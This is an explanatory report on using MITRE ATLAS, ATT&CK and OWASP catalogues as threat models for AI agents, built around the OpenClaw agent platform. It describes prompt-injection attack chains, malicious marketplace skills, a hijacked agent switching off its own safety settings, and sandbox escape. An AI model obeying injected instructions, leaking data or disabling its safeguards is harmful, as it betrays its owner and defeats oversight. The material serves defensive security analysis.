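# Whether using catalogues of attacker techniques as threat models improves the defence of AI agents

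## What is a catalogue of attacker techniques, and how does it differ from a threat model?

A technique catalogue is a public, numbered list of the methods that attackers use against computer systems. The best known is ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains for ordinary computer networks. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue for attacks on AI. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that issues free security guidance, publishes shorter ranked lists of risks. A threat model is a document in which a team sets out what its own system has to protect, who might attack it and how, and what the team will do about it.

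In practice, a team often goes through a catalogue, notes where its system is weak, and treats the result as its threat model. For example, the maintainers of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, published a threat model organised around the ATLAS catalogue. Whether this practice leaves agents better defended depends on a few distinctions that are easy to overlook.

### Agents and prompt injection

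An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, files, accounts or a computer, so it can take actions as well as produce text. The software around the model, called the agent platform, routes messages, runs the tools, stores memory and installs extensions.

Suppose someone asks an agent to draft replies to the week's email. The agent needs access to the mailbox and has to read messages from strangers. One of those messages includes a few lines asking the agent to send over the owner's recent bank statements. A human assistant would find that odd and ignore it, but the model receives the owner's request and the stranger's lines as one stream of text and may act on both.

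Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, like the email. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by staff at the US government's AI standards centre, uses "agent hijacking" for indirect injection that leads an agent into harmful actions.

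Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, divide a model's input into three parts: the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, and data such as web pages, documents and tool results. The model should follow the first two and treat the third only as material to work on. But any token (a word or piece of a word) in the input can influence what the model does next, and measurements they cite show that widely used models do not reliably keep instructions and data apart.

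The harm prompt injection can do depends on what the agent has access to. It can make a chatbot with no tools give a bad answer, but it can make an agent with a mailbox send out bank statements. According to Damianakis and Psounis, practitioners now assume that nothing in a model's behaviour makes an agent safe once it combines private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both said publicly that defenders can contain prompt injection but can't solve it in practice. Defences against it are therefore only partly effective, and someone has to measure how well they work.

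### ATT&CK and ATLAS

ATT&CK arranges attacker behaviour in a hierarchy. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as stealing login details. A technique is a general, numbered method of reaching that goal, such as guessing passwords. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) describes sub-techniques as more specific variants of techniques. Trying one common password against many accounts is a sub-technique of guessing passwords. A procedure is what a particular attacker actually did, such as how a named group tried a common password against a named company's accounts, including the tools and timing it used.

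MITRE lays all this out as a matrix, with tactics as columns and techniques listed beneath them. A technique can appear in more than one column. It can also be carried out in many behaviourally distinct ways, called implementations, and a single cell represents all of them.

MITRE released the current version, ATT&CK v20, on 13 October 2026. Its Enterprise matrix, which covers common operating systems and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). It also includes 44 mitigations and 703 detection strategies. Phones and industrial control systems have separate, smaller matrices.

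ATLAS applies the same scheme to AI systems. It launched in June 2021 with 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). The July 2026 data still links the two catalogues; for example, the reconnaissance tactic (AML.TA0002) includes a pointer to its ATT&CK counterpart (TA0043). The two tactics specific to AI are AI Model Access, which covers how an attacker gets to query a model or obtain its weights, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as training a copy of the model to practise on.

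The May 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS has 16 tactics and 101 techniques, according to a capture of MITRE's data file in AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a glossary entry by the training firm CyberDefenders, puts the total for the same release at about 170 techniques and sub-techniques, and counts 57 case studies. These numbers date quickly because MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly, as *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports.

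The case studies show how defenders can use the hierarchy. In 2020 Microsoft's red team (staff who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses) targeted an internal model that decided requests for cloud resources. According to CyberDefenders, the team queried the model until it could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it mishandled, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. ATLAS breaks an attack like this into a sequence of numbered techniques, and a defender can check which steps anyone would have noticed.

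ATLAS lists prompt injection as AML.T0051. The sub-technique AML.T0051.002 covers injections that a user action or another event sets off, and MITRE's *Triggered* notes that these often target agents. ATLAS and ATT&CK have also begun to overlap. 三村's (2026) *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* reports that ATT&CK v20 added prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents.

Since September 2025 ATLAS data has also included a "technique maturity" label, which grades the evidence that a technique works. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

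- **Feasible**: researchers have shown the technique working in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated**: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized**: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

These labels help a team decide what to look at first, but they only record what has happened to someone's system. A "feasible" technique may work well against a given agent, and may carry the lower label only because no one has yet caught an attacker using it. A technique with a higher label may also have no defence listed. For example, PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the data, links no defence to AML.T0093, which involves planting malicious instructions where an agent will pick them up. It labels the technique "demonstrated" and cites a 2025 exercise in which researchers at Cato Networks injected prompts through Jira Service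 Management, a help-desk product.

### The OWASP lists

OWASP's Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications ranks its entries by importance, and prompt injection has been first in every edition since 2023. Other entries in the 2025 edition include sensitive information disclosure, supply chain vulnerabilities and system prompt leakage. OWASP has since added lists for agents. The first version of its guide *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, published in February 2025, described fifteen threats. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications came out that December and begins with the hijacking of an agent's goals.

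A ranked list of risks and a matrix of techniques serve different purposes. OWASP's ranking gives a developer with limited time a place to start, which MITRE's matrix does not. But the ranking mixes different kinds of entry. Prompt injection is something an attacker does, information disclosure is something the victim suffers, and a supply chain vulnerability is a weakness that may go unexploited for years. One incident can involve all three. Each column of a matrix covers one of the attacker's goals, so a team can trace an attack from first access to stolen data and look for a place to interrupt it. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, find the OWASP list clear and practical, but say it offers limited insight into what an attacker must be able to do because it does not set out to categorise tactics and techniques.

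The number of entries in a catalogue depends heavily on how its makers chose to classify attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft that the US standards institute NIST released for comment in November, sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Kiribuchi and colleagues found that the previous edition listed identical attacks under separate numbers because the attacker's objective differed. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that NIST, ATLAS and OWASP share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection.

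### What a threat model has to answer

Practitioners commonly define a threat model by four questions. The security blog post Darinor's *Threat Modeling for AI Agent Systems* (2026) treats them as common to every practical threat model, whichever framework the team picks:

1. What are we building?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do it well?

A catalogue doesn't help answer the first question, because the answer is a description of one particular system, which no public list contains. The description is usually a diagram of the system's parts and its trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. In the mailbox agent, one boundary lies between incoming mail and the model, and another between the model and the function that sends mail.

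The second question is where catalogues earn their keep. People asked to imagine attacks from a blank page tend to think of the ones they already know. The consultancy page Data Science & Engineering Experts' *MITRE ATLAS Threat Modeling* recommends going through the tactics one at a time, asking what an attacker would do to reach that goal in this system and what in the design makes it easier or harder. Its writers are explicit that this is a prompt for a conversation and that ATLAS is not a checklist. The software consultancy Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) makes a related case for shared vocabulary: without one, its consultants have found, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. (A catalogue can of course become a box-ticking exercise too.)

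A catalogue partly helps with the third question. Both MITRE catalogues include mitigations, but these are general advice. Whether the mailbox agent should have to ask its owner before sending anything depends on how much the owner would lose from a stolen document and how much interruption they will put up with, neither of which MITRE can know.

Answering the fourth question requires evidence from the finished system. A catalogue can supply a list of attacks to try, and MITRE has started to offer more than a list. Cunningham and Dotter describe its playbooks and code for emulating attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. Someone still has to run the attacks and count how many succeed.

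### Mapping, coverage, controls and measured resistance

Take the mailbox agent again, and suppose its developers have written down the risk that a stranger's email redirects it.

Assigning that risk to AML.T0051 is an example of a **mapping**, which assigns a threat, an incident, a control or a test to a catalogue entry. Mapping takes skill. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) maps attacks from written incident reports by hand, choosing first the tactic and then the most specific technique or sub-technique that the evidence supports, and describes this as the hardest part of the work. Mapping alone does not change how the developers' agent behaves.

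**Coverage** is the share of catalogue entries to which a team has assigned at least one control, detection rule or test. If developers decide that 40 ATLAS techniques are relevant and assign something to 30 of them, their coverage is 75%. Against all 101 techniques it is about 30%, so the figure means little without its denominator. Each entry also counts once, however well the assigned control, rule or test works. This matters a great deal for prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis put the number of possible injected texts just 50 tokens long at around 10<sup>250</sup>. Most are gibberish, and the two researchers think the effective ones follow a fairly small number of strategies, but a filter that catches one familiar phrasing is enough to mark the entry as covered.

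A **control** is a measure that prevents, limits or detects an attack. A control listed in a spreadsheet may be planned, switched off, or running on only some of the machines. A deployed control operates in the system people use. If developers ship a change that makes their agent ask before sending any attachment, they have deployed a control. They still do not know how often an attacker gets round it, for example by having the agent paste the contents of a bank statement into the body of a reply.

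**Measured resistance** is how often the system withstands attacks that someone actually runs against it. The usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. The defence rate is the share that fail. Suppose the developers pick five techniques and make 20 attempts with each, 100 in all, and 15 succeed. The attack success rate is 15% and the defence rate is 85%. But if all 15 successes came from one technique, that technique's success rate is 75% (15 out of 20), and an attacker who finds that out would have little reason to use the other four.

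The number of attempts also matters. A model can respond differently to the same input on different runs, so Damianakis and Psounis define the attacker's aim as finding the text with the highest probability of success. In the two public injection competitions whose entries they collected, about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their objective. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker can learn from each failure, and the true figure could be much higher.

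## How does a team turn a catalogue into a threat model for an agent platform?

People install OpenClaw on their own computers and talk to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. The model behind the chat can run shell commands, read and write files, fetch web pages, send messages as its owner and carry out tasks on a schedule. Owners can add skills, downloadable extensions that give the agent new instructions or code. Skills come from ClawHub, a public marketplace where anyone with a two-week-old GitHub account can publish.

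OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* covers the platform and the marketplace. The maintainers published the first version in February 2026 and have revised it since, though it is still labelled "1.0-draft". They worked from a diagram of how data moves through the system and used the ATLAS tactics as headings for the attacks.

### From a diagram to ranked recommendations

The maintainers first set the scope, which includes the software that runs the agent, the gateway (which authenticates callers and routes messages), the messaging channels, ClawHub, and outside programs that supply the agent with tools. Phone and desktop apps are partly in scope.

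Next they draw five trust boundaries:

1. Channel access lies between the messaging apps and the gateway. By default, an unknown sender has to pair with the agent using a code that expires.
2. Session isolation keeps conversations apart and sets which tools each agent may use.
3. Tool execution lies between the agent and the computer. Commands run either in a Docker container, which is walled off from the rest of the machine, or directly on the machine, subject to an approval system.
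4. External content covers web pages, emails and automatic messages from other services. OpenClaw puts markers around this text and adds a security notice for the model.
5. The supply chain boundary lies between ClawHub and the agent. ClawHub checks publishers' accounts and scans their skills.

Six data flows connect these parts. Messages go from a channel to the gateway and then to the agent. The agent calls tools, requests web pages and sends replies, and skill code comes in from ClawHub. The maintainers name a protection for each flow, such as an allowlist of senders for incoming messages and output filtering for replies. This description of the system answers the question "What are we building?" and takes nothing from ATLAS.

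Next, the maintainers sort 22 threats under ATLAS's tactics. Each entry gives the threat's ATLAS number, a description, the way in, the components affected, current mitigations, the remaining risk and recommendations. The token theft entry, under OpenClaw's *Initial access (AML.TA0004)*, describes an attacker who copies login tokens from the agent's files. The only current mitigation is file permissions. The maintainers rate the remaining risk high because the tokens are stored on disk in plain text, and they recommend encrypting them.

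Outsiders can propose threats too. The contributor guide in OpenClaw's *docs* asks them to describe the scenario in their own words and says they don't need to know any framework. The maintainers then check that the attack is feasible and assign the ATLAS number and risk level. For these threats, the maintainers use the catalogue only after somebody has thought of the attack.

The maintainers rate 13 of the 22 threats for likelihood and impact, and use these ratings to assign a risk level and a priority from P0 (immediate) to P2 (medium-term). Threats with the same likelihood and impact don't always get the same risk level. Credential harvesting by a malicious skill and unauthorised command execution both have medium likelihood and critical impact, yet credential harvesting is rated critical and P0, and command execution high and P1. The contributors' guide puts full system compromise in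 the critical band, which if anything is a reason to rate command execution higher. Resource exhaustion and evasion of ClawHub's moderation also have different risk levels, although both have high likelihood and medium impact.

Single threats rarely do the damage alone, so the maintainers also describe three attack chains:

- An attacker publishes a malicious skill, gets it past moderation and harvests credentials.
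- An attacker injects a prompt, bypasses the approval system and runs commands.
- An attacker plants instructions in a web page, and the agent fetches the page, follows them and sends data out.

The last step produces a list of nine open recommendations, ranked by priority and tied to the threats they address. The two with the highest priority (P0) are to run skills in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach, and to check the agent's output before sensitive actions.

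### Following the malicious skill

The malicious skill shows how these steps connect. Skill code crosses the supply chain boundary as it flows from ClawHub to the agent. An entry in OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)* describes an attacker who creates an account and publishes a skill containing hidden harmful code. The maintainers file this threat under the persistence tactic, which covers ways of keeping access, and map it to the ATLAS sub-technique for supply chain compromise through AI software. They rate its likelihood high and its impact critical. The Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model*, which uses a different method, MAESTRO, also rates code injected through skills as critical.

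The February version, OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), lists two controls against malicious skills. ClawHub required publishers to have a GitHub account of a minimum age, and it searched each skill's name, summary, metadata and file paths for suspicious patterns such as "malware", "keylogger" and "seed phrase". It did not search the code, so a credential stealer with a bland name and description would have passed the filter. The maintainers knew this and rated the filter's effectiveness as low.

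The current version describes much better controls. ClawHub's scanner now reads the code itself and looks for dangerous commands, credential harvesting and disguised payloads. A language model reviews each skill when its author publishes it, and VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, also scans it, but both work only where the operator has configured them. Moderation and scanning run again on new versions. The maintainers therefore lowered the remaining risk of a malicious skill from critical to high.

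They did not lower it further, because a skill that gets past the scanners runs with all the agent's privileges and no sandbox separates it from the agent. It can read environment variables and configuration files, and the agent's login tokens are stored in plain text on the same disk. For this reason, OpenClaw's *Collection and exfiltration (AML.TA0009, AML.TA0010)* still rates credential harvesting by a skill as critical.

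Scanning reduces the number of malicious skills that reach users, while a sandbox would limit what a malicious skill can do once it reaches them. The maintainers recommended the sandbox as a top priority in February, and the current version still lists it as unfinished. This may be partly because a sandbox restricts skills that people already use, whereas scanning can be added in front of a marketplace without disturbing existing skills.

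### How well the ATLAS numbers fit

An appendix maps all 22 threats to nine ATLAS numbers:

| ATLAS entry | OpenClaw threats mapped to it |
|---|---|
| Active Scanning (AML.T0006) | Finding exposed gateways; probing channels for AI-run accounts |
| Collection (AML.T0009) | Data theft through web requests; messages sent to an attacker; credential harvesting |
| Supply Chain: AI Software (AML.T0010.001) | Malicious skill; poisoned skill update |
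| Supply Chain: Data (AML.T0010.002) | Tampering with the agent's configuration |
| Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) | Command execution; resource exhaustion; reputation damage |
| AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | Intercepted pairing codes; spoofed senders; stolen tokens; listing the agent's tools; extracting session data |
| Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) | Bypassing command approval; bypassing moderation; escaping the markers around external content |
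| LLM Prompt Injection: Direct (AML.T0051.000) | Direct injection; manipulating the arguments of a tool call |
| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Indirect injection |

The entries for prompt injection, skills and active scanning fit the catalogue's techniques well, but much of the rest fits loosely. OpenClaw's *Impact (AML.TA0011)* section puts three threats under "Erode AI Model Integrity", a name that suggests damage to a model. The three threats are an attacker running commands on the owner's computer, an attacker running up the owner's bill, and the agent sending offensive messages, all of which could happen without any damage to the model.

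"Craft Adversarial Data" is an odd label for bypassing command approval, since the attacker is fooling an ordinary allowlist. The document lists "Collection" as both a tactic (AML.TA0009) and a technique (AML.T0009), so the technique number repeats the tactic and doesn't identify a method. On a strict reading, fewer than half of the 22 threats have a number that identifies how the attack works.

ATLAS has closer entries for several of these threats, including techniques for poisoning an agent's context, changing its configuration and taking data out through its tools. OpenClaw's appendix uses none of them, though they were available at the time. MITRE (2026) drew on agent-specific techniques when it investigated OpenClaw incidents in February, the same month the maintainers published their first version.

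A poor label does little harm if people only read the entry beneath it. OpenClaw's entries are specific about components and mitigations, and each recommendation refers to the project's own threat numbers, so someone could delete the whole ATLAS appendix without affecting the work plan. A poor label becomes a problem when someone uses the ATLAS number to look up attacks. A tester who took AML.T0031 from the appendix and searched for matching attacks would find ways to degrade a model, and would test nothing related to shell commands.

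Counting by number also overstates coverage. Each of the nine numbers has at least one control somewhere beneath it, so a team would report 100% coverage even though the maintainers list the current mitigations for resource exhaustion as "None".

The entry for configuration tampering differed most from actual events. The maintainers mapped it to supply chain compromise through data and rated the remaining risk medium, because the attacker "requires local access" to the machine. An advisory in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes another route. OpenClaw lets the model change some settings through a tool reserved for the owner. Developers kept a list by hand of the settings the model must not change, but did not keep it up to date as they added new ones. If a model controlled by an injected prompt had access to the tool, it could save unsafe changes that survived a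 restart.

Rapid7, a security company, records a flaw of this kind in versions before 2026.4.20 and lists the sandbox policy among the exposed settings. The attacker needed no local access, only a message that the agent would read and obey. The medium rating was too low while the flaw existed, though the fix may have made it accurate again. A mapping to the entry for changing an agent's configuration would not have revealed the bug, but it might have led somebody to ask who could change the configuration and notice that the model could.

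### What changed after the maintainers named the threats

The February version had ten recommendations. The maintainers have since completed one, the VirusTotal scanning, and dropped it from the list. They have also built the core of a second and part of a third.

The second concerns spoofed senders. OpenClaw now grades the identifier attached to a message as "verified", "asserted", "unverified" or "mutable", in descending order of trust. It uses the lower of the allowlist entry's grade and the sender's grade, and by default requires at least "asserted". Some messaging channels have not yet adopted the stronger grades, and the maintainers still rate the remaining risk as medium.

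The third concerns the approval system for commands. An attacker can disguise a forbidden command by wrapping it in another command or chaining several together. In February the maintainers noted that OpenClaw did not clean up commands before checking them. It now unwraps some disguised commands first, which the maintainers judge reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Seven recommendations remain open:

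- sandboxing skills
- checking output before sensitive actions
- limiting how many messages each sender can send
- encrypting stored tokens
- restricting which web addresses the agent can contact
- verifying that nobody has altered the configuration
- signing skill updates and letting users pin a version

It is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the threat model. The VirusTotal work was already under way when the threat model's first version appeared. The identity checks and command clean-up came after a published recommendation, so the threat model may have prompted them. But the maintainers' other projects could have led to the same work. These included a planned review of the entire codebase and a public security roadmap, both of which OpenClaw announced on its security site.

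In February the maintainers rated the remaining risk from direct prompt injection as critical and commented that OpenClaw detected attacks but did not block them. OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)* now makes the rating depend on the backbone model, the language model that the platform runs on. It cites a 2026 crowdsourced competition in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if the agent both carried it out and concealed it. According to the same entry, adaptive attackers, who revise their attacks after seeing how a defence responds, still succeed more than 80% of the time against the best defences.

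An owner learns far more from an attack success rate than from the word "critical", and the rate also gives a practical reason to choose a stronger model. But these rates come from other people's tests of models and defences, and an OpenClaw agent has its own tools, skills and settings. Only tests on OpenClaw itself can show how often attacks against it succeed.

### A list of 22 threats and a list of 37

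OpenClaw's *Threat Model*, on the project's security site, is a second, longer list of 37 threats: 6 critical, 16 high, 12 medium and 3 low. It has six attack chains, compared with three in the documentation, and uses the same nine ATLAS numbers.

The documentation began with the list of 22 threats, so the maintainers did not produce it by cutting down the list of 37. The security site uses its own data file, which OpenClaw (2026) keeps in a separate repository. The maintainers have not published a reason for the difference.

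Most of the difference between the two lists comes from how threats are counted. All 22 threats in the documentation have a counterpart among the 37, and many of the other 15 are the same attacks at another stage. The malicious skill appears four times on the longer list, as a way to get in, run code, stay in and harvest credentials. This one attack therefore accounts for four of the six critical ratings. Stolen tokens and poisoned skill updates also appear more than once.

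A few of the additions are new, such as financial fraud, data destruction, and memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets the agent to store false or harmful text that it will read later. The maintainers map memory poisoning to direct prompt injection, though ATLAS has an entry for context poisoning.

If a team keeps two lists, they can also become inconsistent. The first version of the documentation said a pairing code lasted 30 seconds. The maintainers later changed the figure to an hour for direct messages and five minutes for connected devices, but the security site still gave 30 seconds in May. That is a big difference to someone judging the risk of an intercepted code.

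### Why prompt injection alone does not count as a vulnerability

The maintainers rate direct prompt injection as one of three critical threats. But they will usually close a researcher's report without changing any code if it shows only that a crafted message made an OpenClaw agent misbehave.

OpenClaw's *Security Policy* gives the maintainers' reasoning. They don't treat the model as trustworthy, and they assume that injected text can manipulate it. Protection therefore has to come from outside the model, through login checks, rules about which tools it may use, sandboxing, approvals and the security of the computer itself. A report that someone has fooled the model confirms what the maintainers already assume. If the fooled model also gets past one of the outside barriers, that barrier has a defect developers can fix. The configuration flaw let a fooled model do this, and the project issued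 an advisory.

There are also practical reasons, since OpenClaw has no budget to pay researchers and its maintainers receive many reports generated by AI scanners. They ask every reporter for a working reproduction and a demonstrated impact.

In February, OpenClaw's published policy excluded "prompt injection attacks" without qualification, while the threat model from that month declared nothing out of scope. The maintainers have since narrowed the exclusion to attacks that do not bypass any barrier, and the threat model now refers readers to the policy.

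This position is sound, and OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre take a similar view, but it depends on the barriers being switched on. Sandboxing is off by default, according to the security policy. OpenClaw's documentation from May describes a standard setup, with one trusted owner, in which commands run on the owner's machine without an approval prompt. The maintainers describe this as a deliberate choice for convenience. An injected prompt may be able to run commands on such an installation without bypassing any barrier.

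The threat model's diagram could mislead an owner because it labels the Docker sandbox "default". The entry for command execution more clearly specifies that Docker is the default type of sandbox, and that commands can reach the host when sandboxing is disabled.

The rule also affects one of the maintainers' own attack chains, in which a poisoned web page leads the agent to send data to an attacker. OpenClaw blocks requests to internal network addresses but allows requests to any external address, so the agent can complete the chain using only what its owner permits. On a plain reading of the policy, a researcher who reproduced the whole chain would have no vulnerability to report. The maintainers instead track the gap as recommendation R-007, which proposes an allowlist of web addresses and has been open since February.

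## What does mapping real incidents to a catalogue give defenders?

OpenClaw's maintainers started from a diagram of their own system and asked what could go wrong. MITRE started from four attacks on the same platform that security researchers had already discovered or demonstrated. Its staff broke each attack into ATLAS techniques and looked for techniques that recurred. MITRE published the results on 9 February 2026, six days after the most recent of the four attacks.

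### Four attacks on OpenClaw

- **Exposed control interfaces (25 January).** A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet. The researcher could read login details for connected services and, by chatting to the agent, gain full control of the container it ran in.
- **A poisoned skill (26 January).** Researchers published a skill with a hidden malicious prompt that could run any code on the user's computer. They also exploited flaws in the marketplace to make the skill look trustworthy, with more than 4,000 downloads recorded within an hour.
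- **One-click takeover (1 February).** A researcher showed that an owner who clicked a malicious link could lose control of the whole computer within milliseconds. The attack changed the agent's configuration and broke out of its sandbox.
- **Remote control through a web page (3 February).** Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. An agent that read the page ran the attacker's code, which planted lasting instructions in its future prompts. The attacker could then send it new commands from a remote server.

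MITRE calls these four cases incidents, but researchers were behind all of them and MITRE names no victims. The cases are good evidence of what an attacker could do to an OpenClaw agent, but much weaker evidence of what attackers were doing at the time. MITRE's newsletter *Protecting the Systems Behind Our Everyday* (2026) credits the project with "rigorous testing". This overstates the work, which consisted of analysing and classifying attacks that other people had reported.

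### From separate attacks to chokepoints

A list of the techniques used in an attack doesn't show how one step led to the next. Cunningham and Robbins (2026) argue in *Attack Flow* that defenders need the sequence to see what made each step possible and where they could have interrupted it. They describe MITRE's free tool for drawing attacks as connected steps, which now supports ATLAS. A team can tag each step to show whether anyone detected it and whether the fix is finished.

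MITRE drew the attack paths for OpenClaw on a single graph, which makes it easier to see where they share a technique. The common techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, getting the agent to use one of its tools, and changing the agent's configuration. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) writes that the team used this work to deduce the "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. If many attacks depend on one technique, defending against it is more useful than defending against a technique that only one attack uses.

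A common technique isn't necessarily a choke point, though, because attackers may have an easy substitute for it. A fact sheet by MITRE Engenuity and Picus Security describes a choke point as a technique where many other techniques converge. MITRE's general ranking method, set out in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top ATT&CK Techniques*, treats choke points and prevalence as separate factors, along with how much a defender can do about each technique.

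Prompt injection fits the stricter definition well. Web pages, messages and skills can all carry it, and an attacker who succeeds can then steal credentials, send data out or delete files.

An attacker's ability to change the configuration matters because other defences depend on those settings. One sensible response to the HiddenLayer attack is to make the agent ask its owner for confirmation before it runs a command, but the one-click attacker could switch that confirmation off. A team that adds confirmation therefore also has to protect the settings, which someone who had studied only the HiddenLayer attack could easily miss.

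The graph is much less useful for judging how often attackers use each technique, although MITRE suggests that focusing on the most frequent techniques helps defenders prioritise the most likely vulnerabilities. If a technique appeared in three of the four cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true share of all attacks on OpenClaw would run from about 19% to 99%, even if the cases were a random sample. They were not, because they came from ten days of reports by researchers, who tend to publish what is new and surprising. The reports would probably have missed an attacker who quietly copied login tokens off a disk.

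Bigger collections of reports have a similar problem. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compares 22 public sources of ATT&CK statistics and finds that security vendors report widely different trends. A third of techniques and 85% of sub-techniques appeared in none of the 22 sources. This may be because attackers don't use them or because nobody records their use.

### Looking up a defence

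The most practical part of MITRE's report is a table of 14 techniques. For each one it gives the weakness in OpenClaw that an attacker can exploit and the ATLAS mitigations that apply. Six of the entries are:

| ATLAS technique | Weakness in OpenClaw | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection | The agent follows instructions in search results, messages and skills | Guardrails; limits on tool use with untrusted data |
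| AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software | Skills run with all the agent's privileges and can write to its memory | Tool permissions |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Memory holds web content, owners' commands and skill output without distinguishing them | Memory hardening; logging; separating the agent's components; guardrails; tighter agent permissions |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool | The agent can send data out without approval | Human approval; guardrails; limits on tool use with untrusted data |
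| Escape to Host | An attacker can make commands run outside the container | "Still Under Investigation" |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Content the agent reads can disable its security features | "Still Under Investigation" |

Mapping incidents to a catalogue saves developers work. A developer who has read about the HiddenLayer attack can look up context poisoning and learn that OpenClaw stored a stranger's web page and the owner's commands with no distinction between them, which is a specific enough flaw to fix. The mitigations are vaguer, because "memory hardening" is only a goal and the developer still has to work out what it means for this platform.

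The table also doesn't rank the mitigations by strength. Guardrails, which are filters and rules around a model's input and output, are listed for six of the 14 techniques. Limits on tool use with untrusted data are listed for five, always alongside guardrails. But a filter has to recognise malicious text and usually misses some of it, while a rule that removes the email tool when the agent reads an untrusted page prevents it from sending email even if the attack goes unrecognised.

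Three techniques had no mitigation: malicious links, escape to the host, and changes to the configuration. These are the main steps of the one-click attack, so a defender who looked it up in February would have found no mitigation for them. Configuration changes were also among the recurring techniques, so MITRE had identified a chokepoint but had no defence to recommend for it. The flaw behind the one-click attack is also listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-25253, and that entry ties it to particular versions of OpenClaw. The entry was more useful than the ATLAS numbers to an owner deciding whether to update.

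Even so, OpenClaw did have a flaw that let a manipulated model change its safety settings. This is only one case, seen with hindsight, but a maintainer who took MITRE's short list seriously in February would have had good reason to check who could change those settings.

The investigation also changed the catalogue. MITRE reported seven new techniques, none of which a team working through every ATLAS entry in January would have found there. The catalogue has grown quickly since MITRE began working on agents. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the MITRE project behind this work helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques in its latest phase, but only a little over 10 mitigations. One mitigation can serve several techniques, so the gap in coverage is smaller than the difference in counts, but the blanks in the OpenClaw table suggest that there is one.

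### The case for a shared vocabulary

Supporters of mapping mostly defend it on practical grounds. Cunningham and Dotter credit a shared language with helping to transform ordinary computer security, and think AI security needs one too. Thoughtworks (2026) makes the same case from its consulting work, but places ATLAS only in the "Assess" ring of its Technology Radar, which means worth exploring and ranks below the rings for things worth trying or adopting. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* goes further, claiming that ATT&CK lets a team use data about real attacks and "significantly improve" its threat model. The centre is part of MITRE, which produces ATT&CK, so MITRE is recommending its own product.

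The case for a shared vocabulary is strongest when several organisations have to deal with the same attack. The researcher who finds it, the maintainers who have to fix it and a company that runs the agent may each describe it differently. If they all label it with the same catalogue number, the company can find the other two descriptions, and so can the developers of a different agent with the same weakness.

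Searching for analyses by catalogue number only works if people choose the same numbers for the same attack. MITRE and OpenClaw's maintainers both filed malicious skills under supply chain compromise through AI software. But they chose different entries for configuration tampering and memory poisoning, so anyone searching by number for either attack would find one analysis and miss the other.

### A mapping offered as validation

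Some researchers have also used a mapping to validate a defence. In *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, Arora and Hastings (2025) propose MAAIS, a security framework that sorts the controls for an AI agent into seven layers, from infrastructure to monitoring and audit. To validate it, they assign one or two layers to each of 12 ATLAS tactics. For example, they match execution to the layer that governs what agents may run, and credential access to the layer that manages users and permissions. They ran no attacks and call the exercise preliminary, but they also write that it helps confirm that the design "effectively addresses" attackers' tactics.

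A table like this can show that somebody has considered each of the 12 tactics and decided which layer is responsible for it. It would also usefully expose any tactic that had no layer. But it doesn't show whether a defence is in place, because a company still planning a sandbox would fill in the table the same way as a company with a working one.

Tactics are also a coarse unit. In MITRE's OpenClaw table, the execution tactic covers both malicious links and prompt injection, which need quite different defences. A layer as broad as "Monitoring and Audit" is at least somewhat relevant to almost any attack. With categories this broad, the framework seems unlikely to have failed this test.

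Arora and Hastings's mapping leaves out at least three of the 15 tactics that MITRE counted in ATLAS in September 2025. The missing tactics include AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, the two that are specific to AI, which is a surprising omission in a framework for AI agents. MITRE's OpenClaw table also has gaps, but MITRE labels them, so readers can see where a defence is still missing.

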